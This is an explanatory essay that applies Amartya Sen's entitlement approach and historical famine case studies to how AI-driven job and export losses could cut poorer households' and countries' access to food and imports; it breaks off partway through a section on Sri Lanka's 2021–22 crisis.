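# Economic disruption from advanced AI and access to essentials in poorer countries

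## How people lose access to food while food is still there

Many households in poorer countries buy a large part of their food with wages, earnings from a small trade or money from a relative abroad. If employers and customers can get the same work from an artificial intelligence (AI) system for less, that income could fall within months, while the harvest and the stock in the shops stay the same. Economists have mostly studied such losses in connection with famine. The standard account comes from Amartya Sen, who argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people starve when they can no longer obtain enough food by legal means. A food shortage in the country is one of several possible reasons for that.

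AI systems increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps under little supervision. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its main measure is the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves half the time (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). Models remain weaker on open-ended work that calls for judgment than on coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

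### Endowments, exchange and the entitlement set

Sen starts from ownership. A woman owns a loaf of bread because she bought it with her own money. She had the money because she sold a bamboo umbrella, and she had the umbrella because she made it from bamboo that grew on land her father left her. Each step makes the next one legitimate. In a market economy Sen finds four main rules behind such chains:

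- Trade: people own what they get by exchanging something of theirs with a willing partner.
- Production: they own what they make with their own resources, or with resources they have hired on agreed terms.
- Own labour: they own their capacity to work, and so whatever they can earn or make with it.
- Inheritance and transfer: they own what a legitimate owner willingly gives or leaves to them.

The list is not complete. Ration coupons, for instance, gave people in wartime Britain a claim to food that the market alone did not.

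Sen builds three concepts from these rules, and *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) sets them out most clearly. A person's *endowment* is everything she legally owns or can offer, including land, tools, animals, skills, the ability to work and membership of a community. The *exchange mapping* is the set of rates at which she can turn that endowment into goods. A farmer's mapping includes the yield of the field, and a labourer's includes the wage divided by the price of food. A fisherman depends on the size of his catch and the price of fish relative to rice, while an unemployed person in a welfare state depends on the rate of benefit. The *entitlement set*, which Sen also calls the exchange entitlement of the endowment, is every combination of goods the person could legally obtain from her endowment at these rates. She will choose one of these combinations. If none contains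 enough food to survive on, she suffers an *entitlement failure*.

For someone who has to take prices as she finds them, the mathematics is short. Let *x* be the list of things she owns, including her labour, and *p* the list of prices. She can have any bundle of goods *y* that costs no more than her endowment would fetch:

*p · y ≤ p · x*

Suppose a person has goods and labor *x*, worth *p · x* at current prices *p*, and let *m* be the cost of the cheapest bundle with enough food. Entitlement failure means that *p · x < m*, so she can't afford enough to eat. This can happen because *x* shrinks, as when a family sells its land or an earner falls ill. It can also happen when she still has everything she had before, if food prices rise or the price of what she sells falls.

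Labour has a price only if somebody is hiring, so Sen's formula gives it two prices, a wage for people who find work and a social security benefit for people who do not. Without a benefit system, the second price is zero. AI most directly affects this part of the formula. Suppose a call centre replaces a clerk with an AI agent. She keeps her languages, training and health, so her endowment is physically intact, but it now buys far less. Sen remarks that such shifts are harder to see than the loss of land or cattle.

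### Direct failure and trade failure

A farmer who eats his own rice and loses the crop suffers what Sen calls a *direct* entitlement failure. People who sell something else to buy food can suffer a *trade* entitlement failure. The most food they can buy is the quantity they sell times its price, divided by the price of food. A basket-maker can go hungry because baskets have become cheap, because rice has become expensive, or because customers have stopped buying baskets and she makes fewer. Sen says an involuntarily unemployed labourer is in the same position as a basket-maker without customers.

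Osmani divides the causes more finely, into loss of endowment, failure of production, failure of exchange and failure of transfers. In his example, a fisherman can lose his boat, catch too little, or catch plenty but find that the price of fish has slumped. All three leave him without rice, and all three are trade failures in Sen's sense, because he was going to buy the rice anyway. A failure of transfers, such as the withdrawal of a benefit, fits neither of Sen's terms. Sen's two kinds of failure can also affect the same household. Ethiopian herders drink their animals' milk and also sell animals to buy grain, which gives them more calories for the money, so a drought can reduce both the milk they have and the grain they can buy.

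How people are paid matters as much as how much they own. Sen compares a landless labourer with a sharecropper, who farms another person's land in return for part of the harvest. Neither owns anything but the capacity to work. If a cyclone destroys part of the crop on every farm, the sharecroppers all work and eat a little less, but each still has a share. With casual labourers, landowners keep some and dismiss the rest, whose entitlement falls to nothing. Sharecroppers are also paid in food, whereas a fixed money wage gives no protection when food prices jump. Barbers, rickshaw-pullers and weavers are exposed in the same way as labourers, even where they normally live no worse than the peasants around them.

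These groups lack what Sen calls *trade-independent security*, the ability to feed oneself from one's own resources however the rest of the economy fares. A peasant with enough land may have it, but an industrial worker does not, and neither does an industrialist unless he happens to keep a large store of food. Most people in modern societies live without it, but in rich countries the state guarantees them a minimum. Sen goes as far as to say that without social security, the unemployment of around 1980 would have brought widespread starvation to Britain and America, despite their average wealth. Nobody can test that claim, and families and charities would surely have done something, but Sen is right to focus on social security rather than average wealth. The dangerous stage, in Sen's view, comes after a large class of wage workers has appeared and before social security has reached them.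 A country can be in that stage even while it is growing fast and its people are moving out of farming into paid services.

### Boom famines and slump famines

People can lose access to food in this way whether the economy is growing or shrinking. In a *boom famine*, some people's incomes rise and they buy more food, which raises the price beyond what people whose incomes have not kept up can afford. Sen's main example is Bengal in 1943, where war spending raised incomes in Calcutta but rural labourers' wages did not keep up with food prices. In a *slump famine*, the victims' incomes collapse, as in the Ethiopian province of Wollo after a drought in 1973.

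Food prices rise sharply in a boom famine, but in a slump famine they may hardly move, because the people who need food have no money to buy it. Traders may even carry food out of the stricken area to places where customers can pay. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen describes such cases as a failure of "pull", meaning that the hungry lack purchasing power. He contrasts this with a failure of "response", in which buyers have money but the food does not come. He warns that no single statistic, whether of food output or of food prices, gives reliable notice of a famine. An observer has to follow wages, jobs and prices for each vulnerable group.

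A sudden fall in demand for human work would look more like a slump than a boom, at least at first, so a government that watched only grain prices could miss it. The two patterns may also combine. If AI makes some countries or cities much richer, and they spend part of the gain on food or on the fuel and land used to produce it, people whose earnings have fallen could also face higher prices.

The idea that lost jobs can cause famine is much older than Sen. In his lecture he quotes a passage from Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) about a country where the demand for labour falls every year. People who cannot find work in better-paid trades look for it in the lowest-paid ones, which already have too many workers. The competition pushes wages down to "the most miserable and scanty subsistence". Some people cannot find work even at those wages, and Smith expects "want, famine, and mortality"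 to follow, first in the lowest class and then in the others.

Smith's argument links occupations that seem unrelated. AI agents could leave a field labourer worse off without doing any farm work, if former clerks and typists started looking for the same casual work or stopped employing cooks, drivers and builders. Whether this would happen on a large scale depends on how many people lose office work and how quickly other jobs open up, neither of which can be worked out from Smith's argument.

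### The condition for a wage worker

For a household that lives on wages, Sen's condition reduces to a formula with four quantities on one side:

*food command = (wage × days worked + transfers) ÷ food price*

The household is safe if the result meets its minimum food requirement. Transfers here means any money the household gets without working, such as a pension, a public grant or help from relatives.

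The minimum amount of food a person needs is approximate. Needs vary with body size, climate and how heavy the work is. Sen points out that people have survived on very little, while health keeps improving well above any minimum one might set. The threshold is best read as the middle of a range in which people are at risk.

This example uses invented figures for a farm labourer who supports a household of three. She earns 5 units of money a day, works 20 days a month, and receives 20 units a month from a brother in the city. Grain costs 1 unit per kilogram, and the household needs at least 50 kilograms a month. In an ordinary month she can buy up to (5 × 20 + 20) ÷ 1 = 120 kilograms. The last column shows what is left for grain if the household must first spend 30 units on rent, cooking fuel and medicine.

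| Situation | Days worked | Grain price | Food command if all money buys grain | Food command after 30 units for other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 20 | 1 | 120 kg | 90 kg |
| Work halves | 10 | 1 | 70 kg | 40 kg |
| Grain price doubles | 20 | 2 | 60 kg | 45 kg |
| Both together | 10 | 2 | 35 kg | 20 kg |

If she can spend all her money on grain, she can still buy enough after either shock alone, but when both hit she can buy only 35 of the 50 kilograms she needs. The losses multiply, since the doubled price raises the work she needs to reach the minimum from 6 days a month to 16, and she has only 10. Once she spends 30 units on other needs, either shock alone pushes her below the minimum. Sen's formal definition allows for this, since the minimum can include essential non-food goods as well as food.

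If she spends all her money on grain, halving her work does slightly less damage than doubling the price, because the price rise also reduces what her brother's money can buy. His 20 units now buy 10 kilograms instead of 20. If she sets aside 30 units for other needs, halving her work does slightly more damage, because it takes 50 of the 90 units she had left for grain, while doubling the price halves what those 90 units buy. In the month when both shocks strike, her brother would have to send 50 units to keep the household at the minimum, even with nothing set aside for rent or fuel. If he has lost his own job, perhaps for the same reason that her work has shrunk, he sends nothing, and she can buy only 25 kilograms. Economists call a loss that hits many households at once a shared shock, and it is particularly dangerous because the people who would normally help are in trouble too.

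Halving the wage would have the same effect as halving the days, but how employers spread the cut matters a great deal. If every labourer in the village works half the usual days at the old grain price, each can command 70 kilograms and everyone survives, if they can postpone other needs. If the landowners keep half of the labourers at full time and dismiss the rest, those who stay can command 120 kilograms and those dismissed only 20. The village average is 70 kilograms in both cases. Sen's cyclone example and his objection to lumping people together as "the poor" both rest on this difference. An average fall in earnings, for a country or an occupation, is a poor guide to hunger without knowing who bears it and what else they have.

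### Earnings from abroad

Wages and transfers, two of the quantities in the formula, often depend on customers and employers in other countries, so explaining them requires a few economic terms.

*Remittances* are money that migrants send home to their families. They count as transfers in the household condition. A family owns the money once it arrives, but usually has no legal right to next month's payment.

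*Services exports* are work sold to customers abroad, such as call-centre support, software and accounting. They provide wages for workers at home and bring *foreign exchange* into the country. Foreign exchange is money that sellers abroad will accept, usually dollars or another major currency, and a country needs it to pay for imported food, fuel, medicines and fertiliser. A country that runs short of it is in a position similar to the labourer's, although the comparison is imperfect because it is individual people who go hungry, and they never share the loss equally.

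*AI exposure* is the share of the work in an occupation or a country that AI could speed up or perform. It measures what is technically possible and does not forecast job losses. *Burning the Bridge* (2026), an economic study of what happens when firms hand work to AI agents, warns against confusing exposure with job losses. The best-known index, from the International Labour Organization, measures how exposed occupations are. The share of workers in exposed occupations is not the share of tasks that firms have delegated to AI. To measure delegation across a whole country, researchers would still have to collect representative records.

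### What Sen does not claim

Sen objected to the habit of explaining famines by a fall in the total amount of food per person, an explanation he called *food availability decline*. Readers have often taken him to mean that food supply does not matter, but he accepts that such a fall can cause a famine. It does so through particular people's entitlements: the farmer has no crop to eat, the labourer has no harvest work, and the townsman faces a higher price. Osmani accordingly treats a famine that begins with a food shortage as one kind of entitlement failure, and sees no need to choose between the two explanations. The national total does not explain why a shortage ruins one group and spares another, or why a famine sometimes occurs without any shortage.

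Extra food can help even where supply has not fallen. Sen calls the inference that it would be useless "a particularly dangerous piece of nonsense". More grain on the market usually lowers its price, which helps people whose incomes have dropped, whatever the cause. The labourer who works half her usual days and must spend 30 units on other needs can buy 40 kilograms at a price of 1. If imports lowered the price to 0.8, she could buy 50 and reach her minimum.

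The word "entitlement" is also misunderstood because in everyday speech it suggests something a person deserves. Sen uses it to mean legal command over goods, without implying that anyone's wealth or poverty is morally justified. In this sense, a shopkeeper who refuses to hand over grain without payment violates nobody's entitlement, and neither does a firm that ends a contract because software has become cheaper. Osmani adds that the law here must include established custom, for instance in villages where nobody holds a written title to land. The entitlement set excludes looting, and also charity, since the hungry have no legal claim to it.

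Sen notes that the concept also leaves out people who go hungry because of fixed habits or ignorance, although they could obtain food, and the many famine victims who die of epidemics, which can spread well beyond those who first lost their incomes. In his 1985 lecture he adds the division of food within the family, which the basic version ignores. The labourer's household may command 50 kilograms and still feed one of its members too little. Most importantly, the approach contains no theory of prices or wages. An investigator using it looks at endowments and the terms on which people can exchange them, but needs other evidence to establish how far, and for whom, those terms have changed.

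## What the study of famines confirms and disputes

Sen applied his approach to particular famines, two of which are closely relevant to a loss of earnings: the boom famine in Bengal in 1943 and the slump famine in Wollo in 1973. Critics have since disputed his figures and definitions and faulted him for neglecting war. Some of their objections are valid and limit what these famines can show about job losses in peacetime.

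### Bengal, 1943

Daoud (2017), in *Synthesizing the Malthusian and Senian approaches on scarcity*, sets out the order of events. Japan took Singapore in February 1942 and occupied Rangoon, in neighbouring Burma, in March. The British authorities feared an invasion, so under a "denial policy" they restricted boats and bought up or destroyed facilities that a Japanese army could have used. On 16 October a cyclone and three tidal waves struck western Bengal while the main rice crop was in flower, and a fungus then damaged the crop further. Less rice than usual was left over from the year before. Traders and consumers expected a poor year and began to hoard.

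By December 1942 rice cost twice as much as in January, and by early summer 1943 it cost four times as much, and in some places six times. The government fixed prices and banned exports of rice from Bengal, but it gave priority to feeding industrial workers, whom it needed for the war.

According to figures in *Poverty and Famines*, farm wages in Bengal rose by about a quarter between 1939–40 and 1942–43 while grain prices nearly quadrupled, so a day's work bought about a third as much grain as before. Sen estimated that the food supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years and about 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

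Sen used a sample survey of rural households taken after the famine and found the highest rates of destitution among fishermen, transport workers and farm labourers, and much lower rates among peasants and sharecroppers. The official inquiry of 1945 estimated about 1.5 million deaths, Sen about 3 million, and Osmani 2 to 3 million.

### The dispute over the Bengal shortage

The economist Peter Bowbrick argued in 1986 that Sen had relied on bad data and understated the food shortage, which Bowbrick considered the main cause of the famine. He distinguished shortages by severity. In what he called a first-degree shortage, there is less food than usual, but dividing it differently could keep everyone alive. In worse shortages, some people would starve even if the food were shared perfectly. Bowbrick feared that an economist trained on Sen's theory would mistake a severe shortage for a problem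 of distribution and fail to recommend imports.

Sen answered that he had used the official crop figures, had allowed for errors in them, and stood by the comparison with 1941. He had also never opposed imports. Osmani adds that a remedy does not have to reverse the cause. People can help earthquake victims even though they cannot undo the earthquake, and a government that blames a famine on distribution may still find it easier to import grain than to take it from those who have it.

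The critics' case about the facts of 1943 has grown stronger. Osmani leaves the question of data open, but he says in a note that another critic, Goswami, came closest to a convincing case by reconstructing the supply figures. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda later concluded that the shortage was real. He doubted that speculators had created it and mainly blamed the government's unwillingness to divert food from the war effort. Sen's claim about supply now looks too strong, because a 5 percent gap is small compared with the likely errors in wartime harvest estimates.

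The evidence about who starved is more reliable, since it comes from households and does not depend on the size of the harvest. A larger shortage would help explain why rice became so expensive, but not why fishermen were more likely to be ruined than sharecroppers in the same district.

Part of the dispute came from treating the two explanations as rivals. Daoud separates three things that can change before a famine: the food people need, the food available, and people's entitlements to it. These can change alone or together, giving seven possible combinations. He argues that both sides in the Bengal debate neglected the growth in the amount of food people needed. Osmani goes further and treats "entitlement failure causes famine" as a definition. Harvest figures therefore cannot refute it, but investigators cannot use it to predict anything until they specify whose entitlements fell and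 why.

### Wollo, 1973

The drought in Wollo ruined crops and killed animals, but Sen estimated that food output in Ethiopia as a whole was only about 7 percent below normal. He cites estimates that between 50,000 and 200,000 people died. In Dessie, the provincial capital, grain cost little more than before the drought, and some grain left the province for Addis Ababa and Asmara.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the people of a district spend a total of *M* on grain and there are *Q* kilograms for sale. The price is then

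*p = M ÷ Q*

If a drought halves both the grain supply and what people can spend, the price stays the same and people eat half as much. If their spending falls by more than half, the price drops, and traders can make money by carrying grain out of the district.

In Wollo the drought reduced both quantities. Farmers lost the crops they would have eaten and the crops they would have sold. They dismissed servants and labourers and bought less from craftsmen. Herders lost animals and got less grain for the ones they sold.

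Later studies suggested that Wollo's food supply had fallen further than Sen thought. Stephen Devereux, a development economist, tried in 1988 to reconcile the two views by arguing that the shortage itself hurt the richer victims, while a loss of purchasing power hurt the poorer ones. Osmani replies that this division makes no sense, because anyone who suffers from a shortage suffers a loss of entitlement too. Osmani is right about the definition, but Devereux's question is still a good one because the two groups might need different help. The price evidence also has a weakness, since prices in a provincial capital on a main road are a poor guide to what people paid in villages several days' walk away.

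If AI eliminated jobs without reducing the harvest, *M* would fall but *Q* would not. In a district cut off from other markets, the price of grain would then fall too, partly offsetting the lost income. But most districts are connected to other markets, and traders would sell elsewhere once the local price fell below the outside price minus transport costs. People without work would therefore face roughly the old price with much less money. Drought made Wollo's losses worse, but people can lose purchasing power without one.

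### Darfur, 1984–85

Alex de Waal studied the famine of 1984–85 in Darfur, in western Sudan, which he estimated killed around 100,000 people. He found that many families went hungry rather than sell their animals, tools or seed for food, because they would need them to make a living after the drought. He objected to Sen's definition, under which people starve because they have to, since these families had in some sense chosen to starve.

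Osmani answers that the definition of entitlement failure only needs to cover a longer period. In an example with invented figures, a family needs 50 kilograms of grain a month this year and next. If it keeps its ox, it will have 30 kilograms a month this year and 60 next year, and if it sells the ox, those amounts will be reversed. The family can choose which year to go hungry but can't get enough in both, so it has suffered an entitlement failure over the two years together.

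The reply works, and the example also shows why it matters whether a loss is permanent. Suppose the family could expect 75 kilograms a month next year if it kept the ox. A loan of 20 kilograms a month would then carry it through, leaving it 50 a month this year and 55 next year after repayment without interest. Without a lender it goes hungry this year, even though it will have enough over the two years combined. Going hungry to keep an ox makes sense if the rain will return. A typist who borrows or skips meals until office work picks up is also counting on a recovery, and she ends up worse off if the work never comes back.

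De Waal also found that deaths in different places and social groups had little relation to how much food those groups had lost. Disease caused many of the deaths, especially among small children, after people had moved into crowded places with dirty water. Osmani calls the evidence convincing and accepts that the entitlement approach cannot explain how a famine develops once it has begun. He does not count this as a fault, because Sen meant to explain how famines start. The gap is still serious for anyone trying to prevent deaths, because restoring a family's income may not save a child from measles, and clean water and vaccination may save children even if their parents remain poor.

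### Process, power and theft

Amrita Rangasami objected that Sen looked only at the last stage of famine, mass death. She defined famine as the whole process in which people lose their reserves and their health. Osmani answered that one can define famine by its final stage and still study how it came about, but he conceded that Sen's case studies cover little of the years before each famine.

Utsa Patnaik, whose work Osmani discusses, found that food available per person in Bengal had fallen by about 30 percent between the two world wars. Farmers grew more commercial crops over the same period, but peasants received too little of the proceeds to make up for the lost food. When wartime inflation hit in 1943, they therefore had very little to fall back on. The same wage cut does more harm to a household that has already spent its savings, and measuring only the cut misses this.

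Watts (1991), in *Entitlements or Empowerment?*, finds Sen's approach useful but asks why some classes own so little and have such weak bargaining positions. He looks for the answer in political power as well as in markets, and he counts a weak state among the sources of risk. Between 1980 and 1986, real minimum wages in sub-Saharan Africa fell by 20 percent and imports per person by 65 percent, while governments cut health services and had less money to buy food abroad in an emergency. People with little political power can seldom get a government to spend its remaining money on them.

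War poses the greatest difficulty for Sen's definitions, because they rest on what people can obtain legally. If soldiers take a farmer's grain, it is still legally his, so his entitlement set contains enough food even though he starves. Devereux returned to this problem in *Sen's Entitlement Approach* (2001), arguing that the approach puts economics ahead of the politics of famine and leaves out the violence by which armies and governments take or withhold food. Watts gives the example of southern Sudan in the 1980s, where both the rebels and the government interrupted food relief.

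Osmani answers a similar objection by arguing that a person who cannot get hold of food has no entitlement to it, however much money he has. He adds that war causes famine only by cutting people off from food at some point. That is true, but Osmani is now defining entitlement by what people can actually obtain, while Sen defines it by what the law allows them to obtain. Sen's definition fits a dismissed clerk who can't afford the food in a full shop much better than it fits a town under siege.

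### The famines of 2024 to 2026

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system run by United Nations agencies, charities and other partners, grades hunger in five phases, the last of which is famine. According to the IPC's *Famine in Sudan*, an area is classified in famine only if at least one household in five has an extreme lack of food. Acute malnutrition must also affect about 30 percent of children, or a lower share if health workers measure upper arms instead of weight and height. The Independent explained that at least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five, must also be dying each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease.

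In August 2024 the IPC's review committee confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp of at least half a million displaced people near El Fasher in Sudan's North Darfur. Fighting had driven 150,000 to 200,000 of them there since mid-May, and the warring parties had obstructed aid. The committee blamed conflict and lack of access and, according to UN News' *Famine now prevalent in parts of war-torn Sudan* (2024), thought political will could correct both immediately. In December 2024 it confirmed famine in two more camps near El Fasher and in the Western Nuba Mountains. The IPC's *Sudan* (2025) added El Fasher itself and the besieged town of Kadugli.

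The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) confirmed a famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and called it "entirely man-made". Israel rejected the finding. Food supply and access to food had both failed. The war had damaged nearly 90 percent of the Gaza Strip's cropland by late July 2025, along with most of its greenhouses and farm wells, and restrictions held up aid from outside.

War has remained the main danger since then. *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Food Programme issued in November 2026, names conflict as a primary driver in 12 of the 16 places where the agencies expected hunger to worsen. They saw a risk of famine in 13 areas of Sudan through January 2027. Food security in Gaza had begun to improve after the ceasefire of October 2025. The IPC's *Sudan* (2026) describes a severe drought on top of the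 war, with incomes falling while cereal prices rise.

People in these places also lost earnings. FEWS NET (2024), the American-funded famine early warning network, found that the siege had sharply reduced what people in Zamzam earned from daily labour and petty trade, which many of them depended on to buy food. An economist could call this a trade entitlement failure, but restoring those earnings would not have reopened the roads closed by the siege.

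### What a peacetime collapse of income might look like

None of these famines began with a loss of jobs or export earnings in peacetime, which is some reassurance. When shops have stock and roads are open, a government or charity can reach hungry people with money or grain, but a siege prevents this. Economic losses can still do considerable harm even if nobody declares a famine.

The 2026 Global Report on Food Crises counted 266 million people in 47 countries and territories with acute food insecurity in 2025. *Recurring shocks and persistent structural vulnerabilities are making food crises more protracted* (Food Security Portal, 2026), which summarises the report, lists conflict as the main cause for 147.4 million people, extreme weather for 87.5 million and economic shocks for 29.8 million. Economic shocks were the main cause for about one person in nine, a smaller share than in earlier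 years. The numbers of countries listed under the three causes add up to 47, which suggests that each country was counted under only one. A labourer in Sudan who lost her job because of the war would then count under conflict, so the figure for economic shocks probably understates how many people went hungry because they lost income.

The thresholds also matter because they measure how concentrated deaths are. In a town of 100,000 people, the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 a day comes to 20 deaths a day, or 7,300 a year. If lost earnings raised the daily death rate in a country of 10 million from 0.2 to 0.3 per 10,000, there would be 100 more deaths a day, or 36,500 a year, five times the town's total. Yet the country's death rate would be less than a sixth of the famine threshold. These figures are invented and cannot be used to estimate how many deaths a given fall in income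 would cause.

Such a loss would be easier to detect in clinics and schools than in famine declarations. Families might eat cheaper and less varied food, put off treatment, or take children out of school to work. Child malnutrition and deaths could rise over several years, in many districts at once. To notice the change, researchers would need data from before the loss, but the Food Security Portal warns that cuts in funding and access have weakened the systems that collect such data. Missing data can prevent a classification even in the worst emergencies. The IPC Famine Review Committee judged conditions in North Gaza to be similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, but had too little evidence to classify the area.

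### What carries over

The famine studies give good reasons to look at occupations first. Bengal's fishermen and farm labourers fared much worse than its sharecroppers, and this holds regardless of who is right about the rice harvest. For AI, this means asking which workers would lose customers, who depends on those workers' spending, and whether any of them can grow food or claim a benefit. The studies do not show that AI would cause famine, and they give no figure for how far earnings would have to fall to cause one.

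Food prices matter to farming families as well as to clerks and drivers. By the early 1960s, people in Nigeria's cocoa belt bought 56 percent of their calories, according to figures Watts cites, so a fall in the price of cocoa could leave them short of food even after a good harvest.

National or provincial averages can hide the fact that some people cannot afford enough food. In Bengal in 1943, according to Sen's figures, food supply across the province was slightly below its recent average and farm wages were higher than before the war, but many labourers could no longer buy enough rice.

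## How a country loses the means to import essentials

Many poorer countries import some of their grain, along with much of the fuel used to take it to market and the fertiliser that local farmers use. A country that runs short of foreign exchange has to import less of these goods, which can leave the labourer in the earlier example with less work and more expensive grain.

### The import-capacity account

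A country's *import capacity* is the quantity of goods and services it can buy abroad in a given period, usually a year:

*import capacity = (goods exports + services exports + remittances + aid + net borrowing and investment + reserves drawn down − debt service) ÷ import prices*

Goods exports are crops, minerals and manufactures. Services exports include tourism, because foreign visitors pay for work done in the country. Remittances count as a source of foreign currency because a migrant's family usually changes the dollars it receives into local money, and an importer can then buy those dollars. Aid may come as money or as grain.

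Net borrowing and investment means new foreign loans and investment, minus the money that residents and investors move abroad. It excludes interest and repayments on old loans, which are counted as debt service. *Foreign exchange reserves* are the foreign currency and other liquid foreign assets that a central bank holds and can sell to importers when other sources of dollars fall short. Economists often measure reserves by how many months of imports they would pay for.

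The quantity a country can import is the dollars it has to spend divided by import prices. If wheat and oil become 10 percent more expensive, the same dollars buy about 9 percent less. A country's *terms of trade* are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. When they worsen, the country has to sell more jute or tea to buy each shipload of grain.

This table uses invented figures for a country that loses half its services exports and a quarter of its remittances. Foreign lenders then stop making new loans, and import prices rise by 10 percent.

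| Billions of dollars | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Goods exports | 5 | 5 |
| Services exports | 3 | 1.5 |
| Remittances | 4 | 3 |
| Aid | 1 | 1 |
| Net borrowing and investment | 2 | 0 |
| Reserves drawn down | 0 | 0 |
| Debt service | −3 | −3 |
| Dollars left for imports | 12 | 7.5 |
| Import capacity at ordinary-year prices | 12 | 6.8 |

The country's earnings fall by 2.5 billion dollars, about a fifth of its previous import spending, but its import capacity falls by 43 percent. If food, fuel, medicines and fertiliser used to cost 6 billion, it can still buy the same quantity of them, but it has less than 1 billion left for other imports. These include spare parts and the cloth that factories make into clothes for export, so cutting them may reduce the next year's earnings.

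Several of a country's sources of foreign currency can shrink together because they have common causes. A recession abroad reduces tourism, export orders and the money migrants send home. Lenders then refuse new loans because the country has less income to repay them, while its existing debts still fall due in dollars. AI could have a similar effect if it replaced both call-centre staff at home and migrants doing office work abroad within the same few years.

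### From lost earnings to dearer food

At first the central bank can make up the difference from its foreign currency reserves. In the example, reserves of 4 billion dollars would keep imports at their old level for about eight months. Shops stay full and the exchange rate hardly moves, so most people notice little. If earnings do not recover before the reserves run out, the country faces the same gap with no reserves to cover it.

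Once the central bank stops selling dollars, importers compete for the few that remain and the currency falls. The effect on a worker who buys imported grain is easy to calculate:

*grain per day's work = daily wage ÷ (dollar price of grain × local money per dollar)*

If the price of a dollar rises 80 percent and a worker's wage stays the same, a day's work buys 44 percent less imported grain. Locally grown food usually becomes more expensive too, because people switch to it from imports and traders may be able to export it.

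Governments often respond by rationing fuel and restricting imports they consider inessential. Without enough fuel, farmers cannot run pumps, fishermen cannot reach deep water and lorries cannot take crops to market. A shortage of fertiliser reduces the harvest a season later. By then many firms have cut jobs because they lack power or materials, and food prices rise again while fewer people earn a wage.

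People who buy most of their food with local wages or pensions lose the most. They include many small farmers, who harvest too little to feed their families all year. Others may gain, as Ravallion notes of economic shocks in general (*Famines and Economics*, 1996). A farmer with surplus rice gains if he still has a good crop and the price of rice rises faster than his costs. A family that receives dollars from abroad gains if local prices rise more slowly than the dollar.

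### Bangladesh, 1974

In Bangladesh, the Brahmaputra flooded repeatedly between late June and September 1974. The floods damaged one rice crop during harvest and then the seedlings and young plants of the main winter crop. According to Sen, the price of coarse rice rose by 78 percent between July and October and doubled in Mymensingh and Sylhet districts. The government declared a famine in late September, and at one point nearly 6,000 relief kitchens were feeding 4.35 million people, more than 6 percent of the population. The official death toll was 26,000. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose data Sen used, suggested about a million excess deaths between August 1974 and January 1975 and half a million more over the following year.

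Yet Bangladesh had more grain per person in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Sen puts it at 15.9 ounces a day, up from 15.3 in 1973. Grain per person also rose that year in Mymensingh, Rangpur and Sylhet, the three districts that a survey team from the Bangladesh Institute of Development Studies classed as famine districts.

Sen's total for 1974 includes the winter rice harvested by January 1974, but not the flood-damaged winter crop whose harvest began that November. He says in a note that counting the later crop instead turns 1974 from a peak into a trough. Ravallion puts the harvest after the worst months about 5 percent below the one before the famine, which had been above average. Sen's method is the right one for measuring what people could have eaten in September, but traders who expected a poor winter crop had a reason to hold rice back, which could raise prices before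 the shortage arrived. The floods cannot explain the whole price rise, however, because the price of rice had already risen about 70 percent between December 1973 and April 1974. Sen thought a study of demand and the money supply might help explain that earlier rise.

The floods also came when farm labourers normally find the most work. In one village, people ordinarily did about 4,800 days of cultivation between mid-June and mid-July and nearly as many in the following month, but only about 500 between mid-September and mid-October. Labourers who lost the summer's work had little chance of making it up before November.

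Those who did find work could buy much less with their pay. In October 1974 a day's rural wage bought 45 percent less rice than in October 1973. In Mymensingh, money wages fell by 31 percent between June and October, and the rice a day's wage could buy fell by about 70 percent. In villages surveyed by the Bangladesh Institute, the death rate during the famine months was 88 per 1,000 among wage labourers, compared with 38 among farmers. Jute growers also suffered because jute had lost value relative to rice.

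Meanwhile, competition from Indian jute and low world prices had reduced Bangladesh's export earnings. Grain had become more expensive on world markets, and credit was scarce. The government was so short of dollars that it cancelled two orders with American grain companies for delivery that autumn.

In September the United States threatened to cut off food aid because Bangladesh was selling jute to Cuba, and American law barred countries that traded with Cuba from receiving this aid. The American ambassador formally asked Nurul Islam, who headed the Planning Commission, to end the exports. Islam replied that he was shocked to see such a poor country pressed to export less. Bangladesh gave in, but by the time American food began arriving again, the autumn famine was largely over. Bangladesh imported 105,000 tons of grain in September and October, less than a fifth of what it had imported in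 the same months of 1973.

Prices had risen and labourers had lost work before September, so the missing shipments did not start the famine. Unusually large imports in July and August had made up for much of the later gap. But the government depended on its own stocks to feed people who had no money. In October the kitchens in Mymensingh and Rangpur gave each person only 452 calories of wheat a day, compared with 2,069 in Pabna, which was not a famine district.

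Alamgir argued that the government could have distributed more of its grain. A rough calculation supports him. At 400 grams a day each, 4.35 million people need about 52,000 tons a month, and government stocks never fell below 130,000 tons that year. But the government also had a rationing system to supply, and it had a reason to hold grain back because it could not tell when the next ships would arrive. The shortage of dollars and the dispute over Cuba probably worsened the famine mainly by encouraging the government to hold back grain.

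### Sri Lanka, 2021–22

Sri Lanka was much richer than Bangladesh had been, but its government could absorb few policy mistakes. The International Monetary Fund's *Sri Lanka* (2023), a report on its rescue loan to the country, dates the most damaging decisions to late 2019, when a new government cut income tax and value-added tax. The cuts cost the government more than 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The pandemic then nearly stopped tourism, the main source of foreign exchange, and reduced remittances. Public debt rose from 89 percent of GDP in 2019 to 114 percent in 2021.

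After rating agencies downgraded Sri Lanka, it could no longer borrow on international markets, which it had relied on to manage its debts, according to FM magazine's *How Sri Lanka's economy spiralled into crisis*. The government still kept repaying its foreign bonds, and from April 2021 the exchange rate was in effect fixed. Early in 2022, the IMF (2022) blamed the shortage of foreign currency on large debt payments and a wider current account deficit, the gap between what the country spent abroad and what it earned there.

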